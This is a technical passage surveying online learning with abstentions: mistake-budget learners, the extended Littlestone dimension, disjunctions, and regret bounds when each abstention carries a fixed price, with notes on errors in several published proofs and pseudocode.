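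The learner could avoid more abstentions by using an absolute volume as its threshold and resetting that threshold after each mistake, as in the finite-class algorithm. Once the budget is used up, the learner can ignore any label whose share is smaller than the small cube, since the true label always keeps that cube. With exact volumes, this would reduce the limit for k = 10 from 1,137 to about 260.

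### Estimating the vote by sampling

Computing the exact volume of such a region is impractical because the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known fast solution. But there are fast methods for drawing random points from the region, and each point is a weight vector that can vote on the new input.

Sayedi and colleagues' learner draws 16C ln T points for each input, where T is the number of inputs in the stream. If at most 8 ln T of the points vote for one label, the learner predicts the other. If both labels get more votes than that, it abstains. In the example with k = 10 and a million inputs, the learner draws about 7,200 points per input and abstains when each label gets at least 111 votes. A label with a 1/C share would get about 221 votes on average, so it is very unlikely to fall below the cutoff.

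Sampling weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, a misleading sample can cause an extra mistake, so the learner stays within its mistake budget only with high probability. Second, the proof shows only that each abstention removes at least 1/(8C) of the region, which raises the limit on abstentions in the example from about 1,137 to about 9,100.

The number of samples also grows with C, so with a very small budget the algorithm is slow and abstains often. At k = 1, C equals R, and the learner would have to draw more than 10^15 points for every input.

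The number of coordinates matters even more. Flemotomos (2018), in *The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions*, recalls that the perceptron, a much simpler algorithm, learns a separator with on the order of 1/γ² mistakes and no abstentions, regardless of the number of coordinates. For γ = 0.1 this is about 100 mistakes. With 10 coordinates, the volume method needs only half as many, but with 1,000 coordinates and a budget of 100 mistakes, its bound on abstentions exceeds 10^25. The sampling algorithm is therefore useful mainly when there are few coordinates.

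### Disjunctions with far fewer mistakes

For disjunctions, a simple rule can bring the number of mistakes below p/3. The learner chooses a whole number m, predicts + on any uncertain meal with at least m unsettled ingredients, and abstains on uncertain meals with fewer. Each mistake clears at least m ingredients, so the learner makes at most p/m mistakes. However, it may have to abstain on many small meals. With 100 ingredients, all of them triggers, and m = 4, an adversary can serve all 161,700 combinations of three ingredients, and the learner has to abstain on every one.

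According to Demaine and Zadimoghaddam's *Learning Disjunctions* (2013), the best earlier polynomial-time algorithm for εp mistakes needed on the order of p^(1/ε) abstentions. They reduced this to (1/ε)^(2^O(1/ε)) · p, where O(1/ε) is at most a constant times 1/ε, so for any fixed ε the number of abstentions grows only in proportion to p.

Their method extends the idea of pairs. Suppose milk has appeared with many partners in two-ingredient meals that caused reactions. Either milk is a trigger, or all of those partners are. The algorithm then predicts + on meals that contain milk instead of abstaining. If that is a mistake, milk is harmless and all the partners are triggers, so a single mistake identifies many triggers.

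Flemotomos works through the general version for a limit of p/m mistakes, where m = 1/ε. The algorithm records groups of 2 to m ingredients that must contain at least one trigger. A smaller set of ingredients becomes critical once it lies inside enough recorded groups of one size, as milk did above. On an uncertain meal, the algorithm predicts + if the meal has more than m unsettled ingredients or contains a critical set. Otherwise it abstains, and if the patient reacts, it records the meal's unsettled ingredients as a new group.

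Each mistake on a large meal clears more than m ingredients, so there are at most p/(m + 1) such mistakes. If the algorithm is wrong about a critical set, every ingredient in the set is harmless, so the rest of each group containing the set must include a trigger. This gives the algorithm many smaller groups at once, and it keeps a collection of them that do not overlap. The thresholds for becoming critical are high enough to limit mistakes on critical sets to at most (m − 1)p/m³, so the total number of mistakes is at most p/m.

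Critical sets also limit the abstentions, because they stop the algorithm from recording too many groups that share the same ingredients. But the thresholds are enormous, and Flemotomos writes the resulting bound as m^(4^(m+1)) · p abstentions. For m = 3, the factor is 3^256, or about 10^122, so the new bound is smaller than p³ only if p is greater than about 10^61. The result shows that linear growth is possible, but its proof gives no useful guarantee for problems of realistic size. For p/3 mistakes, the pair algorithm needs fewer than 2p abstentions.

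Demaine and Zadimoghaddam also give an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows more slowly than p. It makes on the order of p log log p / log p mistakes and p² log log p abstentions, and takes roughly p³ steps per answer. According to Flemotomos, it uses random sampling much as the algorithm for linear separators does. The general finite-class algorithm can achieve on the order of p / log p mistakes and p² abstentions, but it takes about 2^p steps per answer.

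### A lower limit on mistakes

Demaine and Zadimoghaddam proved that p / log p mistakes is essentially the limit, however much computing time the learner has. If the number of mistakes grows more slowly than that, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any fixed power of p. This was the first lower bound for this problem.

The class of singletons suggests a short argument for such a limit. The ingredients form k + 1 blocks of s ingredients each, where s is even. Half of the ingredients in each block are harmless and the rest are triggers. The adversary serves only meals that consist of half of one block. In each block, only the meal made up of all the harmless ingredients is safe, so finding it is like finding the special string in the singleton class.

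When the learner abstains, the adversary reveals a reaction, which rules out only the meal just served. If the learner predicts, the adversary reveals the opposite label and moves on to the next block. A learner allowed k mistakes must get through at least one of the k + 1 blocks without a mistake. In that block it must abstain on all but one of the possible meals, which is C(s, s/2) − 1 abstentions, where C(s, s/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the block.

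For 100 ingredients and a budget of 9 mistakes, the blocks have 10 ingredients and the adversary can force 251 abstentions. With a budget of 4, the blocks have 20 ingredients and the adversary can force 184,755. The general finite-class algorithm guarantees at most 10,240 abstentions with the first budget and about 5.2 million with the second, so the number needed in each case lies between these bounds.

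C(s, s/2) nearly doubles with each ingredient added to a block, so the abstentions stay below a fixed power of p only if s is at most on the order of log p. With blocks this small, there are at least on the order of p / log p blocks and about as many mistakes. The fast 2013 algorithm makes about log log p times this minimum number of mistakes, a factor of just over 4 for a million variables.

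## The exact trade-off for any hypothesis class (2016)

The best upper and lower bounds on abstentions for disjunctions are far apart. For learners that never abstain, however, Littlestone's mistake trees give the exact number of mistakes for every hypothesis class.

Zhang and Chaudhuri extended those trees to learners that may abstain and may make up to k mistakes, for any k. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner with this budget can guarantee not to exceed on a realizable stream. It depends on the structure of the class as well as its size, and it applies to infinite classes.

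### Trees with solid and dashed edges

In Littlestone's trees, the adversary always reveals the label the learner did not predict. A learner that may abstain has a third possible answer, so the adversary must also decide which label to reveal after an abstention.

An extended mistake tree contains that decision. Each internal node holds an input and has two children, one for − and one for +. A solid edge to each child stands for a mistake, and a single dashed edge to one of them stands for an abstention. Each leaf holds a hypothesis that fits all the labels on the path down to it. The branches may differ in length, whereas those in Littlestone's trees are all equally long.

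The adversary starts at the root and shows the learner the input there. If the learner predicts a label, the adversary reveals the opposite label and follows the solid edge for it. If the learner abstains, the adversary follows the dashed edge and reveals the label on it. Every round is nontrivial until the path reaches a leaf. The learner makes one mistake for each solid edge on the path and one abstention for each dashed edge.

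A learner with budget k never follows a path with more than k solid edges. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore call a tree (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k solid edges has length at least m. The extended Littlestone dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the largest m for which H has a (k, m)-difficult tree, or infinity if there is no largest m.

For the same four thresholds h₁ to h₄, where hᵢ labels x as + exactly when x ≤ i, one extended tree has 2 at the root. Its − branch ends at h₁ and its + branch leads to 3. Below 3, the − branch ends at h₂ and the + branch leads to 4, which has h₃ and h₄ below it. All the dashed edges are on the + side. A learner with k = 0 has to abstain in three rounds, on 2, 3 and 4, so the tree is (0, 3)-difficult.

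The same tree is a poor choice for the adversary when k = 1. The learner can predict + on 2, and if that is a mistake, the path ends at h₁ after one round. The adversary does better with the balanced tree, which has 3 at the root and 2 and 4 below it, because every path has length 2.

### The recursion and the optimal learner

For a finite class, a recursion gives the dimension. Let V be the version space and x an input on which the hypotheses in V disagree. Let V₊ be the hypotheses in V that label x as +, and V₋ those that label it as −.

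The adversary chooses x and a label y to reveal if the learner abstains. Let z be the other label. An abstention leaves the learner with V_y and a budget of k, while wrongly predicting y leaves it with V_z and a budget of k − 1. The learner could also wrongly predict z, but that leaves V_y with one mistake fewer, which is never better than abstaining. So for k ≥ 1,

ELdim(V, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min( ELdim(V_y, k), ELdim(V_z, k−1) ).

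At k = 0 the learner has to abstain, and the formula becomes 1 plus the largest value of ELdim(V_y, 0). The dimension is 0 when V contains a single hypothesis.

The optimal learner, which Zhang and Chaudhuri call the extended standard optimal algorithm, uses these values to choose its answer:

1. If every hypothesis in V gives x the same label, predict that label.
2. If they disagree and k = 0, abstain.
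3. Otherwise, compute the dimension that would remain after each possible answer. This is ELdim(V₋, k−1) if a prediction of + is wrong, ELdim(V₊, k−1) if a prediction of − is wrong, and the larger of ELdim(V₊, k) and ELdim(V₋, k) after an abstention. Give the answer with the smallest value.
4. After a mistake or an abstention, remove the hypotheses that were wrong. After a mistake, also lower k by 1.

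(The published pseudocode has the condition in step 1 the wrong way round, although the comment beside it is correct.)

When k = 0, the learner needs one abstention to tell two thresholds apart. With three thresholds, the adversary can show an input that separates one from the other two, then reveal the label those two share. Two thresholds remain, which require one more abstention, so the dimension is 2. The same argument shows that the four thresholds have dimension 3.

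With k = 1, two thresholds again have dimension 1. So do three, because any input on which they disagree separates one from the other two, and the learner can predict the label of the pair. If that is a mistake, only one threshold remains. The learner can then compare its three answers on each input to the full class:

| Input | Remaining if + is wrong | Remaining if − is wrong | Remaining after abstaining | Best answer |
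|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | + |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | − |

The adversary's best choice is 3, which leaves a dimension of 1 whatever the learner answers. This gives 2 nontrivial rounds in total, compared with 3 at k = 0.

The optimal learner also avoids the unnecessary abstention that the 2010 algorithm makes on Littlestone's class of nine hypotheses. With k = 2, a wrong prediction of − on a₆ leaves a dimension of 2, while a wrong prediction of + leaves only 1, so the optimal learner predicts + against the majority. For this class the recursion gives 7 nontrivial rounds at k = 0, 3 at k = 1 and 2 at k = 2.

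### Why the two guarantees meet

Suppose ELdim(H, k) = m. The adversary can then use a (k, m)-difficult tree against any deterministic learner that stays within its budget. The learner's path has at most k solid edges, so its length is at least m. Every round on the path is nontrivial, so no such learner can guarantee fewer than m nontrivial rounds.

The optimal learner never needs more than m, because each nontrivial round lowers the dimension of what remains by at least one. Suppose instead that on some input x all three answers could leave a dimension of m or more. Because abstaining could leave that much, V_y has dimension at least m with budget k for some label y. Because wrongly predicting y could too, V_z has dimension at least m with budget k − 1, where z is the other label. The adversary could then put x at the root, attach a difficult tree for each part, and draw the dashed edge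 to V_y. This tree would be (k, m+1)-difficult, which contradicts ELdim(V, k) = m. So at least one answer leaves a dimension of m − 1 or less, and the learner chooses it.

The dimension counts mistakes and abstentions together, but it also determines how many abstentions are necessary. If the adversary forces m nontrivial rounds and at most k of them are mistakes, at least m − k are abstentions. A learner can achieve this number with a small change to the algorithm. Once the remaining dimension is no larger than the remaining mistake budget, it switches to Littlestone's algorithm and stops abstaining. This is safe because L is never larger than the extended dimension. (Adding a dashed edge to each node of a Littlestone tree of depth L gives an extended tree in which every path has length L.)

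Before the switch, each abstention reduces the difference between the remaining dimension and the remaining budget by at least one, and a mistake never increases it. The difference starts at m − k, so the learner abstains at most m − k times. The learner therefore needs exactly one abstention for the four thresholds with k = 1.

When k = L, the extended dimension equals L and the learner needs no abstentions. Larger budgets do not lower it any further.

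These results are for the worst-case stream, and a learner that is optimal there can do worse than another on ordinary streams. Daga and Ramu compared two learners, neither of which ever abstains, on intervals over 4,095 points, with a random target and the points in random order. The worst-case optimal learner made 10.96 mistakes on average, while the one that runs a binary search for each endpoint made 8.04.

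### Thresholds are the hardest finite class

For most classes, nobody has worked out the dimension exactly. Zhang and Chaudhuri give an upper bound that needs only the number of hypotheses. ELdim(H, k) is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|.

The bound holds because any class with dimension t or more at budget k has at least N(t, k) hypotheses, where N(t, k) is the sum on the left. At k = 0, each of the t abstentions removes at least one hypothesis and at least one remains at the end, so the class has at least t + 1 = N(t, 0) hypotheses.

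For larger k, the recursion gives an input that splits the class into two parts. Both have dimension at least t − 1, one with budget k and the other with budget k − 1. If the claim holds for these smaller cases, the parts have at least N(t−1, k) and N(t−1, k−1) hypotheses. These add up to N(t, k), because C(t−1, i) + C(t−1, i−1) = C(t, i).

Thresholds reach this bound exactly. They form an ordered chain that an input can cut at any point. If the chain has N(t, k) thresholds, the adversary cuts it into pieces of N(t−1, k−1) and N(t−1, k) and draws the dashed edge to the second piece. Each piece is a shorter chain that the adversary can cut in the same way. For example, N(3, 1) = 7, so with k = 1 the adversary can force three nontrivial rounds with seven thresholds, but only two with four, five or six.

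The table gives the exact values for 1,000,000 thresholds.

| Mistake budget k | Nontrivial rounds | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 | 1,412 |
| 2 | 181 | 179 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 |
| 4 | 42 | 38 |
| 5 | 31 | 26 |
| 9 | 20 | 11 |
| 19 | 19 | 0 |

The abstentions for k = 0 to 5 match those of the egg-drop rule, so no deterministic learner can improve on that rule for thresholds. The second column stops falling at k = 13, where the learner needs 19 nontrivial rounds, 6 of them abstentions. After that, each extra mistake in the budget replaces one abstention.

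No class with a million hypotheses is harder than thresholds at any mistake budget k, but many are far easier. Singletons, for example, are as hard as thresholds at k = 0 but need no abstentions at k = 1.

The same binomial count applies to a related problem in which the cautious answer is to reject rather than abstain. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, programs that learn to check a language model's reasoning one step at a time. Accepting a bad step is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because later steps build on the error, whereas after a rejection the model can try again.

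Balcan and colleagues therefore set a budget of k wrong acceptances and minimized the total number of mistakes. A rejection resembles an abstention, except that it doesn't count against the learner when the step is wrong. They defined a tree and a dimension for this setting, and proved that a class of n verifiers can be learned with at most t mistakes, where t is the largest number for which C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ n.

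Two examples show how much the value of a larger budget depends on the class. If each of n verifiers rejects a single different step, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the worst-case number of mistakes from n − 1 to 1, as with singletons. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a larger budget makes no difference. The learner can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject everything else. Each wrong rejection adds a legal move to the list, so the number of mistakes is at most the number of possible moves. A learner allowed to accept bad steps cannot guarantee fewer.

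### When abstentions cannot replace mistakes

For infinite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri replace |H| in the bound with a count of paths in a complete tree of depth t, which can have any inputs at its nodes. They count only the paths whose labels fit some hypothesis in H. A finite class has at most |H| such paths, because each hypothesis fits only one. An infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension L has at most C(t, 0) + … + C(t, L).

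The bound is then the largest t for which C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k+1) is at most the maximum number of such paths. If k is at least L, this gives L nontrivial rounds, which Littlestone's algorithm achieves. If k is below L, every t satisfies the inequality when the number of paths is estimated from L alone, so that estimate gives no finite guarantee.

Some classes have no finite guarantee. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, and each hypothesis labels at most l of them + and the rest −. Zhang and Chaudhuri call this class the unions of at most l singletons, and its Littlestone dimension is l. A learner allowed l mistakes can predict − on every new input and never abstain.

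With a mistake budget of only l − 1, the learner faces an adversary that shows a new input on every round, revealing the opposite label if the learner predicts and − if it abstains. A + appears only after a mistake, so there are at most l − 1 of them, and the next input could still have either label. The learner can therefore never be certain of −, and once its budget is gone it has to abstain on every new input. The extended dimension is infinite for every k < l and equal to l for every k ≥ l.

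In a finite version with a million inputs and l = 5, the same adversary forces a mistake or an abstention on every input as long as k is at most 4. A learner allowed 4 mistakes therefore needs 999,996 abstentions in the worst case, while one allowed 5 needs none. Each of the first four mistakes saves one abstention, and the fifth saves the remaining 999,996. For thresholds, by contrast, the first mistake saves the most.

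Some infinite classes need few abstentions even when the mistake budget is below L. One example combines infinitely many singletons with a special input whose label can be + or − independently of the rest. This class has L = 2, but a learner with a budget of one mistake needs only one abstention. The learner abstains on the special input the first time it appears and predicts − on all other inputs until it sees a +.

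### Streams that deviate from the best hypothesis

Realizability is a strong assumption because one mislabelled input can eliminate the best hypothesis. Zhang and Chaudhuri relax it by assuming the labels come from a rule that differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. Let H_l be the class of all such rules. The stream is realizable for H_l, so the learner can run the optimal algorithm on H_l instead of H.

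These exceptions can force an unbounded number of abstentions even if the learner already knows the best hypothesis. Suppose H contains only the rule that labels everything as −. Then H_l is the class of unions of at most l singletons, so no finite number of abstentions is enough when k is below l. The same limit applies to every class on an infinite domain, because the adversary can pick any hypothesis and add exceptions to it.

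For some infinite classes the limit is even higher. If H is the class of unions of at most L singletons, H_l is the class of unions of at most l + L singletons. The learner then needs a budget of at least l + L mistakes to guarantee a finite number of abstentions.

Randomization helps learners that never abstain, but it does not remove these limits. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2022) showed that the lowest expected number of mistakes such a randomized learner can guarantee is half the average length of a random path down a mistake tree, maximized over trees whose branches may have different lengths. For the four thresholds, the lowest guarantee is 1 expected mistake, compared with 2 mistakes for a deterministic learner.

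When both abstentions and exceptions are allowed, Zhang and Chaudhuri let the learner choose probabilities for +, − and "I don't know". Its penalties for mistakes and abstentions are proportional to those probabilities, and its total mistake penalty must not exceed k, where k is less than l. Again let H contain only the rule that labels everything as −. On each new input, the adversary reveals + if the learner gives − a probability above k/l, and reveals − otherwise.

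Each + label adds more than k/l to the learner's expected mistakes, so there can be at most l − 1 of them before the total exceeds k. On every other round, the learner puts a probability of at least 1 − k/l on answers other than −. Any of this probability placed on + counts toward expected mistakes, which total at most k, so the rest must go to abstaining. With l = 2 and k = 1, a stream of 1,000 new inputs therefore forces at least 498.5 expected abstentions, and this minimum grows linearly with the length of the stream.

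A finite guarantee becomes possible for any finite class once k is at least l. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the optimal algorithm then has at most

e(k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l))

nontrivial rounds, where e is about 2.718. The exponent is the one for a realizable stream with a budget of k − l, as if the first l mistakes went on the exceptions.

The formula simplifies a sharper condition from the proof. H_l has at most |H| times as many paths as the unions of at most l singletons, so the number of nontrivial rounds is at most the largest t for which

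C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H| · (C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l)).

For 1,000 hypotheses and l = 2, the two versions give these limits:

| Mistake budget k | Simplified formula | Sharper condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,155 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 344 | 110 |
| 5 | 92 | 26 |

The smallest workable budget is again an expensive one, and a single mistake beyond it removes most of the abstentions.

For infinite classes, the corresponding bound is (k+1)e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−L)), provided that k is at least l + L. It is finite but can be extremely loose. When H is the class of unions of at most one singleton, l = 2 and k = 3, the bound is about 11,924 nontrivial rounds. Counting paths directly lowers the bound to 14, and the true value is 3.

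### Weighted votes instead of exact dimensions

Computing the extended dimension is the main obstacle to using the optimal algorithm. Zhang and Chaudhuri note in *A Potential-based Framework for Online Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* that researchers believe this is intractable, like computing the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Zhang and Chaudhuri propose a simpler learner that gives each hypothesis a weighted vote, and assume that some hypothesis in H is wrong on at most l rounds.

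This assumption differs slightly from the earlier one because it counts rounds, so the same input can be an exception once but not the next time. It also covers advice from N experts, at least one of whom makes at most l mistakes. Attaching the round number to each input makes all inputs distinct, so the two assumptions agree.

The learner starts with a limit on nontrivial rounds, which it calculates from |H|, k and l. Let t be the number it has left under that limit, and let k now be its remaining mistakes. For each input, it does the following:

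1. For each label in turn, suppose that it is the true one and count the errors of every hypothesis on this input and the earlier nontrivial rounds.
2. Give a hypothesis with j errors the weight C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l−j), or 0 if j is more than l. Add up the weights to get a total for the label.
3. If one label's total is below C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k), predict the other label. If neither is, abstain.
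4. After a mistake or an abstention, record the true label and lower t by 1. After a mistake, also lower k by 1.

(The published pseudocode leaves out the last term of the sum in step 3. A learner with no mistakes left would then abstain on every input.)

A hypothesis's weight is the number of ways to distribute its remaining permitted errors over the next t nontrivial rounds. When l = 0, the weight is 1 for every hypothesis that has never been wrong and 0 for the rest, and the algorithm becomes the egg-drop rule.

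With 1,000 hypotheses, l = 2 and k = 3, the limit is 110 nontrivial rounds. On the first input, a hypothesis that agrees with the supposed label has weight 6,106, and one that disagrees has weight 111. The threshold is 221,926. If 18 hypotheses vote for −, the total weight for − is 218,910, so the learner predicts +. If 19 do, the total is 224,905 and the learner abstains. On a realizable stream with a budget of one mistake, it would predict + with as many as 44 votes for −. It has to abstain at a smaller minority here because even the best hypothesis can be wrong.

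The guarantee follows from two properties of the weights. The total never falls below 1, because the best hypothesis never exceeds l errors. The totals for the two labels never add up to more than the total before the input. A mistake therefore leaves only the smaller of the two label totals, and an abstention reduces the total by at least the threshold. Zhang and Chaudhuri call any weighting with these two properties an admissible potential. Another admissible potential multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a constant factor after each error, as in the standard weighted majority algorithm.

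With the binomial weights, the limit on nontrivial rounds equals the largest t that satisfies the sharper condition above, so the simpler learner achieves the table's values of 3,000, 110 and 26. The paper's final statement omits the factor e from the simplified limit, although the calculation just before it includes it.

The algorithm is tractable only when the learner can list the hypotheses, because it has to update a weight for each one. This rules out disjunctions of many variables. Zhang and Chaudhuri also define potentials for infinite classes, but computing these requires summing terms over every possible labelling of the past nontrivial inputs and using the Littlestone dimension of many subclasses. The learner also has to know l in advance, and they left open whether other potentials could give parameter-free algorithms.

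## Paying a fixed price for each abstention (2018 to 2022)

A mistake budget is awkward to set when no hypothesis is perfect, because the right size depends on how often the best hypothesis will be wrong. For future work, Zhang and Chaudhuri suggested a different model, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake and a fixed penalty c for each abstention. The learner tries to keep the total penalty low.

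If the labels are random, every learner has a high total loss, so total loss alone is a poor measure of success. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed expert in hindsight. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a hypothesis or a human adviser, and the learner hears from N of them on each round. If the best expert makes 100,000 mistakes in a million rounds and the learner's mistakes and abstentions add up to a loss of 100,030, the learner's regret is 30. A bound on regret requires no assumption about how good the best expert is.

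### Chow's rule

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the option to abstain to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a learner knows how likely each label is, and it incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention. If it predicts the more likely label, its expected loss is the chance that this label is wrong. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when that chance exceeds c.

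A bank that screens card payments with c = 0.2 should predict when a payment is 90% likely to be genuine, because calling it genuine has an expected loss of 0.1. If the payment is only 70% likely to be genuine, the expected loss rises to 0.3, so the bank should abstain and have someone check, for a loss of 0.2.

With two labels, predicting the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining can help only if c is below 1/2, the average loss from guessing by coin toss. In online learning, though, the learner doesn't know these probabilities, and an adversary doesn't have to choose labels at random.

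### Experts that can abstain

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) studied experts that can abstain. Each expert has one rule for predicting and another for deciding when to abstain. On each round the learner picks an expert and does what that expert does. If the learner abstains, it does not see the true label, so it knows only the losses of the experts that also abstained, which are all c. For example, a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question never finds out whether its first answer would have been right.

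The algorithm EXP3-ABS, designed for streams chosen by an adversary, keeps a weight for each expert and picks an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight. It divides each loss it observes by the probability of observing it, so its loss estimates are right on average despite the missing labels. Its regret is at most √(2(1 + c²)T ln N). With N = 1,000 experts, T = 1,000,000 rounds and c = 0.4, this bound is about 4,003.

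A simple example shows that regret must grow with √T in this setting, even for a learner that sees every label. One expert always abstains, the other always predicts +, and each label is − with probability c. Abstaining and predicting + both add c to the learner's loss on average, and predicting − adds more, so the learner's average total loss is at least cT. But regret compares the learner with whichever expert did better, and the second expert's number of mistakes varies randomly around cT, so the better expert's loss averages less than cT. Over a million rounds with c = 0.4, the average regret is at least about 195.

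Cortes and colleagues also cover infinite families of experts whose rules change gradually with the input. For inputs with p coordinates, the regret bound grows roughly as T^((p+1)/(p+2)). The bound also includes the number of inputs on which the best expert is close to the boundary between predicting and abstaining.

### Missing labels can mislead the learner

The hidden labels cause a different problem when the inputs and labels are independent draws from one distribution. A standard method for such data, called UCB, picks the expert with the lowest average loss so far after subtracting a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for experts with fewer observations. Cortes and colleagues found that trying to speed this up by updating every expert whose loss the learner can work out can bias the averages.

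Suppose inputs fall equally often in the left and right halves of an interval, and c = 0.3. The red expert is wrong on 10% of inputs on the left and abstains on the right, so its average loss is 0.2. The blue expert always predicts, and is wrong on 30% of inputs on the left and never on the right, so its average loss is 0.15.

If the early inputs come mostly from the left, red looks better and the learner starts to follow it. It then abstains on the right and receives no labels there, so it can measure blue's loss only on the left, where blue's average loss is 0.3. The learner can go on choosing red indefinitely, with an extra loss of 0.05 per round.

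One safe remedy is to use one expert's rounds to update a second expert only if the second abstains whenever the first does. The learner then sees every loss required for the update. This rule wastes a lot of information, because two experts may abstain on almost the same inputs and still fail this condition.

Their algorithm UCB-GT relaxes the rule. It estimates from past inputs how often the first expert abstains while the second predicts, and shares information if this is rare enough. When a label is missing, it records a loss of 0 for the second expert. This biases the average in the second expert's favour, but the bias stays small because such cases are rare. For a fixed set of experts and a fixed distribution, the regret grows only with log T.

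Cortes and colleagues compared the algorithms on ten datasets. Eight came from a public repository, one consisted of images reduced to 25 features, and one was synthetic. Each run used 2,000 experts, formed by pairing each of 100 random linear separators with each of 20 abstention rules. The runs lasted 10,000 rounds, with c set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The results were averages over five random draws of the data and five sets of experts.

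UCB-GT had lower regret than both plain UCB and the version with the safe rule on every dataset and at every abstention price. On most datasets, its regret was close to that of a learner that saw all the labels. It shared information across 1 to 3 million of the 4 million ordered pairs of experts, compared with about 200,000 under the safe rule. The separators were random rather than trained, so the experiments compare ways of choosing among experts and do not measure the accuracy of a practical system.

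Cortes and colleagues note that KWIK is a limiting case of the price model if the learner sees every label. In that limit, a mistake has infinite cost and an abstention has finite cost, so no finite number of abstentions can outweigh one mistake. A budget of k mistakes has no exact equivalent in the price model, because mistake k + 1 has the same cost as the first.

### Replacing coin tosses with abstentions

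In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) changed this setting so that only the learner can abstain and so that it sees the true label on every round. These two changes allow a regret bound that does not grow with T.

Their starting point is a standard learner that never abstains. It gives each expert a weight, reduces the weight after each mistake, and predicts each label with a probability equal to that label's share of the weight. If 70% of the weight is behind +, it predicts + with probability 0.7. It could get the same result by predicting + with probability 0.4 and tossing a fair coin otherwise, since the coin adds another 0.3 to the probability of +. Neu and Zhivotovskiy replace the coin toss with an abstention:

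1. Start every expert with weight 1.
2. On each round, let u be the share of the total weight behind the less popular label.
3. Abstain with probability 2u. Otherwise predict the more popular label.
4. See the true label and multiply the weight of every wrong expert by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate.

A coin toss has an average loss of 1/2, whichever label is true, and an abstention has a loss of c. The learner's average loss per round therefore falls by 2u(1/2 − c) = u(1 − 2c), which is 0.06 in the example with c = 0.4.

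The price affects the learning rate but not the rule for abstaining. If the experts predicting − hold only 10% of the weight, the learner still abstains a fifth of the time, even at c = 0.4. Under Chow's rule, the learner would predict if the weights were true probabilities, but they only summarize the experts' past mistakes.

The learner also needs to randomize. Suppose one expert always predicts + and another always predicts −. An adversary facing a deterministic learner can reveal the opposite of every prediction and + after every abstention. If the learner abstains A times in T rounds, its total loss is cA + (T − A). The better expert makes at most T/2 mistakes, because exactly one expert errs on each round. It also makes at most T − A mistakes, because the + expert is right after every abstention. The regret is therefore at least cT/2, or 200,000 over a million rounds with c = 0.4.

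### Why the regret stops growing

The proof tracks the total weight of the experts. Let r be the share of the weight on experts that are wrong in a given round. The total is then multiplied by 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)). Neu and Zhivotovskiy use a quantity called the mix loss, which measures this drop:

m(r) = −(1/η) ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−η))).

The total weight starts at N. If the best expert makes B mistakes, its weight ends at e^(−ηB), so the total weight ends at e^(−ηB) or more. The mix losses over the whole stream therefore add up to at most B + (ln N)/η. If the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss in every round, its regret is at most (ln N)/η.

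Without abstentions, the expected loss is r. The mix loss equals r at r = 0 and r = 1, but is up to η/8 lower in between. These gaps can add up to ηT/8 over the stream. A smaller η reduces this total but increases (ln N)/η, and the best η gives a regret of √(T ln N / 2).

With abstentions, the expected loss is r − (1 − 2c) · min(r, 1 − r). Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at a height of c when r = 1/2. For c = 0.4 and η = 0.2, the mix loss at that point is about 0.475, so the learner's loss of 0.4 is below it. The mix loss curves upward and therefore lies above its tangents at r = 0 and r = 1. The learner's two lines stay below these tangents if

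(1 − e^(−η))/η ≥ 2c and (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 2(1 − c).

A learning rate of η = 1 − 2c satisfies both conditions, so the regret is at most (ln N)/(1 − 2c), however long the stream is.

The paper's main theorem allows η = 2(1 − 2c), which would halve this bound, but the proof relies on the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which is false for every positive η. With c = 0.4 and r = 0.95, for example, the expected loss (0.9400) exceeds the mix loss (0.9393). The error changes the constant but not the order of the bound, and the paper's introduction gives the safe version, (ln N)/(1 − 2c).

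The table compares the limits on regret for 1,000 experts and a million rounds.

| Learner | c = 0.4 | c = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 1,858 | 1,858 |
| Abstains, η = 1 − 2c | 34.5 | 345 |
| Abstains, largest η that meets both conditions | 19.5 | 175 |
| Abstains, as stated in the theorem | 17.3 | 172.7 |

Over 100 million rounds, the first row would rise tenfold and the others would stay the same. On short streams, the ordinary bound can be lower. For example, with η = 1 − 2c and c = 0.49, abstaining improves the bound only after about 34,500 rounds. The learner can use the ordinary learning rate on shorter streams, so it can always get the better of the two guarantees.

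Counting each abstention as 0.49 of a mistake makes abstaining only slightly better than a coin toss, but it makes random labels a poor strategy for the adversary. Without abstentions, every learner makes about 500,000 mistakes on a million random labels, while the luckiest of 1,000 random experts makes about 498,400. That difference is the source of the √T term. With abstentions, a learner that always abstains has a total loss of only 490,000, which is lower than the luckiest expert's. To cause regret, the adversary has to make some experts clearly better than others, which also helps the learner find them.

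### A matching lower bound

Neu and Zhivotovskiy proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor when c is between 1/4 and 1/2. For any number of experts N and any T of at least 4 ln N, they constructed a set of experts for which an adversary can force regret on the order of the smaller of (ln N)/(1 − 2c) and √(T ln N).

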